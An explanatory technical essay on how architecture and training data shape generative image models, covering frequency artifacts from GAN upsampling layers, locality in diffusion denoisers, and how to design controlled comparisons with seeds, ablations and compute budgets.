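The detector was trained on pictures made with transposed convolution, so the low rates don't show that the new pictures are indistinguishable from photographs. A detector trained on the new pictures might find other differences. Inserted zeros gave the worst spectra but the best FIDs, which shows that the spectrum and overall quality are separate properties.

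The result was similar on photographs of bedrooms. In StarGAN, which alters existing faces, bilinear scaling avoided the error but nearest-neighbour scaling did not. Chandrasegaran and colleagues offer counterexamples to the belief that convolutional generators inherently get high frequencies wrong, and a few good counterexamples are enough to refute a claim that general. They don't claim that changing the last step always works. Their results still support a narrower version of Durall and colleagues' proposal: in these GANs, inserting zeros in the last step reliably leads to the error.

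A 7×7 filter after inserted zeros can do everything that a 5×5 filter can do after nearest-neighbour scaling, except perhaps at the borders. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies each value once, which is the same as inserting zeros and then adding each value to its neighbour with a filter of width 2. Following that with a filter of width 5 gives a combined filter of width 6, which fits inside a 7×7 filter. Yet the 7×7 versions had the error in all three GANs, while the 5×5 versions with nearest-neighbour scaling avoided it. So the design affects which filters training finds, even where it doesn't prevent them from producing the right spectrum. Chandrasegaran and colleagues note that the usual GAN objectives give no direct incentive to correct the spectrum.

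In a trained DCGAN, the last layer has one filter for each of the three colours. Zeroing the red filter would remove the high-frequency errors in red along with everything else that is red. Comparing the spectrum before and after each layer would reveal more, because it would show where the errors enter. Replacing the inserted zeros with interpolated values in the trained network wouldn't be a substitute for retraining. The filter learned from inputs in which three of every four values were zero, so in flat areas its response to interpolated values would be about four times too strong on average. Even after correcting for this, the experimenter would be testing a filter that was trained on a different kind of input.

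### Locality in diffusion models

A diffusion model whose network reached the lowest possible training error would only copy its training pictures. For a noisy picture *x*, with noise of standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training pictures y_i:

D(x) = Σ_i w_i · y_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − y_i‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to 1. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training picture. Real models often produce new pictures, so their networks must depart from the ideal denoiser in some useful way.

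Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derive new pictures from two properties of convolutional networks. A denoiser is *local* if its output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel. It is *equivariant* if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, or D(Ux) = U·D(x) for every shift U. The best local denoiser has separate weights for each pixel *p*:

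D(x)(p) = Σ_i w_i(p) · y_i(p)

Here w_i(p) depends only on how well training picture *i* matches the noisy picture in the patch around *p*. Different corners of the result can therefore come from different training pictures. If the denoiser is also equivariant, a patch can come from any position in a training picture. Suppose the training set has two pictures, one all black and one all white, and the patches are 3×3. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two pictures, but the local one can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

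Kamb and Ganguli compared the pictures this formula produces with those from trained networks, starting both from the same noise. Across two convolutional designs and four collections of small pictures, the median r², the share of the variation in the network's picture that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so nothing keeps the number of legs consistent between distant parts of the picture.

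The match is impressive, but Kamb and Ganguli took the patch sizes from the trained networks. It therefore shows that a local rule describes these networks well, not that convolution made them local. The ResNet can use information from at most 17×17 pixels at each step, and the U-Net can use the whole 32×32 picture, so neither design forces a network to use patches as small as 5 pixels. Kamb and Ganguli have more direct evidence about equivariance. The zeros that usually pad a picture's borders give the network information about position near the edges. *Circular padding* removes this information by making the left edge continue at the right edge. When they trained ResNets that way on handwritten digits, the pictures looked more like textures and less like digits.

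Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace locality to correlations between pixels in the training pictures. They start from the best *linear* denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. If the data have mean zero, it multiplies the noisy picture by

L = Σ_k [λ_k / (λ_k + σ²)] · u_k u_kᵀ

The u_k are the principal components, the patterns along which the training pictures vary, and λ_k is the variance along each. The filter keeps patterns that are strong compared with the noise and suppresses the others.

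A two-pixel example shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. To estimate one pixel when the noise has variance 1, the filter gives that pixel's noisy value a weight of 0.37 and its neighbour's a weight of 0.28. When the noise has variance 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight is 0 at every noise level. This calculation doesn't limit how far the filter can reach. In photographs, correlations are usually strongest between nearby pixels, so the filter depends mostly on nearby pixels, and on fewer of them as the noise falls. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) proves a related result for Gaussian signals whose power falls with frequency as it does in photographs, but its error bound is too loose to predict the size of the neighbourhood.

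Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel affects one output pixel. The patterns were almost the same in a U-Net, a diffusion transformer and the linear denoiser, but they changed with the data. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the sensitivities weren't local and followed correlations across distant parts of the face, such as the eyes. In the most direct test, the researchers added a W-shaped correlation to the training pictures and trained a diffusion model on them, and the W appeared in the model's sensitivity.

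They also built a formula that compares the noisy picture with the training pictures only within a mask. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) explains that the mask comes from the Wiener filter, and therefore from the data, so the formula doesn't need a patch size measured on a trained network. The formula matched a trained U-Net better than the earlier ones did. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on this account and argues that hiding parts of the pictures during training changes the correlations, which in turn changes the locality.

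In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither locality nor data statistics alone can explain the generated pictures. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 pictures from CelebA and generated pictures from the same noise. A U-Net's pooling layers shrink its feature maps, so adding pooling layers makes each output pixel depend on a larger area of the input.

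| U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 4 pooling layers | Mostly copies of training pictures |
| 3 pooling layers (the standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| 2 pooling layers | Highly distorted |
| 3 pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred |
| 3 pooling layers, circular padding | Features that ignore their position in the picture |

The last two variants have the same reach as the standard one, so reach can't explain why their pictures differ from the standard variant's. The training data can't explain any of the differences, because it was the same for all the variants. Levine and Weiss also prove that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser always generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. A linear denoiser can therefore have the same sensitivity pattern as a U-Net and still produce very different pictures.

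Their comparison has weaknesses. They judged the pictures by eye and don't report repeating the training with other seeds. Adding a pooling layer can also add weights, and larger networks tend to start copying sooner. The copies from the variant with four pooling layers may therefore be partly due to its size and the training time, as well as its reach.

### An experiment that would divide the accounts

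The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Lukoianov and colleagues explain which input pixels affect an output pixel, and they accept that the architecture influences picture quality. Levine and Weiss compare the pictures but don't measure those sensitivities. Both could be right, because the data may largely determine which pixels a network with a wide reach is sensitive to, while the architecture strongly affects what the network does with the information from those pixels.

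A good test would shuffle the pixels of every training picture in the same way. If pixel 5 moves to position 800 in one picture, it moves there in all of them. Former neighbours are then still correlated but may be far apart. The experimenter would train networks on the ordinary and the shuffled pictures and measure which input pixels affect each output pixel:

| | Ordinary pictures | Shuffled pictures |
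|---|---|---|
| Narrow reach | Nearby pixels | Nearby pixels, since the network can't use others |
| Wide reach, if the data determine locality | Nearby pixels | Former neighbours, wherever they are now |
| Wide reach, if convolution determines locality | Nearby pixels | Still mostly nearby pixels |

The experiment with the W suggests that a network with a wide reach will follow the data, at least partly. Shuffling is a harsher test because it leaves few useful correlations between adjacent pixels. To test the claim by Levine and Weiss too, the experimenter would vary the padding and the number of channels, put the pixels back in order, and compare the sensitivities and the pictures. If reducing the number of channels blurs the pictures but hardly changes the sensitivities, the architecture must affect the pictures through something other than locality.

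Zeroing weights in a trained network can't show whether its architecture explains its behaviour. If the experimenter zeroes everything but the centre of each filter and the pictures become incoherent, the trained network was using neighbouring pixels. But the architecture and the data together shaped its weights, and removing some of them doesn't show which of the two was responsible for the rest. Zeroing also can't widen a network's reach to test whether it would then use distant pixels.

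### Designing the comparison

**Changing one thing at a time** is difficult. To correct the spectrum, Durall and colleagues added a penalty for wrong spectra to the training objective, but they also replaced the layers after the last enlarging step with three layers of 5×5 filters. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that the published code also used nearest-neighbour scaling in that step. They trained the three GANs with the new layers but without the penalty, and report that this was enough to correct the spectrum, although elsewhere they list the DCGAN version as an exception. The FIDs were also better without the penalty, at 73.6, 78.3 and 55.5 compared with 99.2, 86.2 and 60.8.

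When a new design needs two changes, training all four combinations shows what each contributes and whether they depend on each other. Changing even one layer can introduce a second difference. The original GANs had 4×4 filters in the last step, while the new versions had 5×5 filters, with over 50% more weights per filter. The cleanest comparison therefore uses 5×5 filters for both interpolation and inserted zeros, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues included it.

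The networks should also be similar in size and computation, because leaving out a component usually makes a network smaller. Widening the remaining layers restores the number of weights but is itself a second change, so it is best to train one version that lacks the component and another that also has wider layers to compensate. Karras and colleagues made a similar comparison when they redesigned StyleGAN. On faces, the redesign lowered FID from 4.40 to 3.31 at the original network size, and from 3.98 to 2.84 with larger networks. Size doesn't explain the improvement, because it was about 1.1 points in both cases.

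Training two designs for the same amount of time does not always make the comparison fair. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) call controlled comparisons of architectures "delicate" and, for that reason, use only one type of network. They trained U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million weights on small photographs. Larger networks started copying the training pictures sooner, and larger training sets delayed this. After the same number of steps, one design may still be producing new pictures while another has started to copy. In a typical run, FID also fell, rose and fell again, so which of two designs looks better can depend on when the experimenter stops. Comparing the designs throughout training avoids this problem. Each design should also get the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate, since settings tuned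 for the old design will favour it.

**Several training seeds** are necessary because two runs of the same design differ. Karras and colleagues computed each score ten times with different random seeds, but this measures the uncertainty from generating pictures, not from training. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation *s*, detecting a true difference *d* reliably takes about

n = 16 · (s/d)²

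runs of each design. (This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.) If *s* is 0.1 FID points, a difference of 0.1 needs 16 runs of each design. Replacing instance normalization changed FID on faces by only 0.01, from 4.40 to 4.39, which says almost nothing about quality. The droplets went from nearly every picture to none, and that doesn't need 16 runs to be convincing.

Retraining a GAN also loses the advantage of paired pictures, because two GANs trained from different seeds generally turn the same random numbers into unrelated pictures. Pairing can still help with diffusion models, which often produce similar pictures from the same noise when trained on the same data. Pairing reduces the uncertainty from generating pictures, but the number of training runs still limits any conclusion about the design.

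The data should vary too, because a design change can have different effects on different data. One step in the redesign of StyleGAN added a penalty meant to make the generator respond more smoothly to its input. This lowered FID slightly on faces, from 4.38 to 4.34, but raised it on cars, from 2.83 to 3.43. In the locality dispute, varying the data is the only way to test one of the two explanations.

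Training a full design, a smaller one and a smaller one with extra width, each with five seeds on two datasets, takes 30 runs. Levine and Weiss report that their experiments took at most about 12 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, 30 runs would take 15 days. For a large text-to-image model, even two runs may be impractical. A report of the comparison should give the computation per run and the total number of runs, including failed and tuning runs, so that readers can judge how thoroughly each design was tried.

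### When retraining is too expensive

Smaller models are usually the best substitute for the large one when testing a claim about design, because the experimenter can still train them from scratch, change one thing and repeat the runs. But the effect may change with scale. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out most blocks of a ResNet-152 did far more harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Marion and Wu saw FID fall, rise and fall again on CIFAR-10 but not in similar experiments on ImageNet. Training at three or four sizes is much more informative than training at one. If the effect stays the same or grows steadily, it is reasonable to extend the trend to a somewhat larger model. If it shrinks towards zero, the small models are poor evidence about the large one.

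Brief fine-tuning after a removal, like removal alone, can show what the smaller design can do but not what it can't. If the lettering on signs stays bad, the training may have been too short, or the inherited weights may have been a poor starting point. The same problem arises with unwanted features, such as the droplets in StyleGAN images. If an experimenter replaces instance normalization in a trained generator and fine-tunes it briefly, any remaining droplets may be left over from the old training. A generator trained from scratch with the new design might never form them. Measuring the property after several lengths of fine-tuning helps, because if it is still changing, the measurements don't yet establish what the design can do.

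**Comparing released models** requires no training. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared four diffusion models for CIFAR-10 with the ideal denoiser. Two were convolutional U-Nets, two were based on transformers, and their training settings differed considerably. All four departed from the ideal denoiser at similar noise levels and in similar ways. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) also describes diffusion transformers as local denoisers, so locality isn't confined to purely convolutional networks.

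Similarity between models that differ in many ways is useful evidence, because all their differences are unlikely to cancel out by chance. A difference between two released models is much harder to interpret, since the architecture, data, training time or tuning could have caused it. Similarity can also have more than one explanation. Niedoba and colleagues attribute the shared errors to a local bias common to the networks, but the four models were also trained on the same pictures. The explanation based on data statistics predicts the same errors, so telling the two explanations apart would require models trained on different data.
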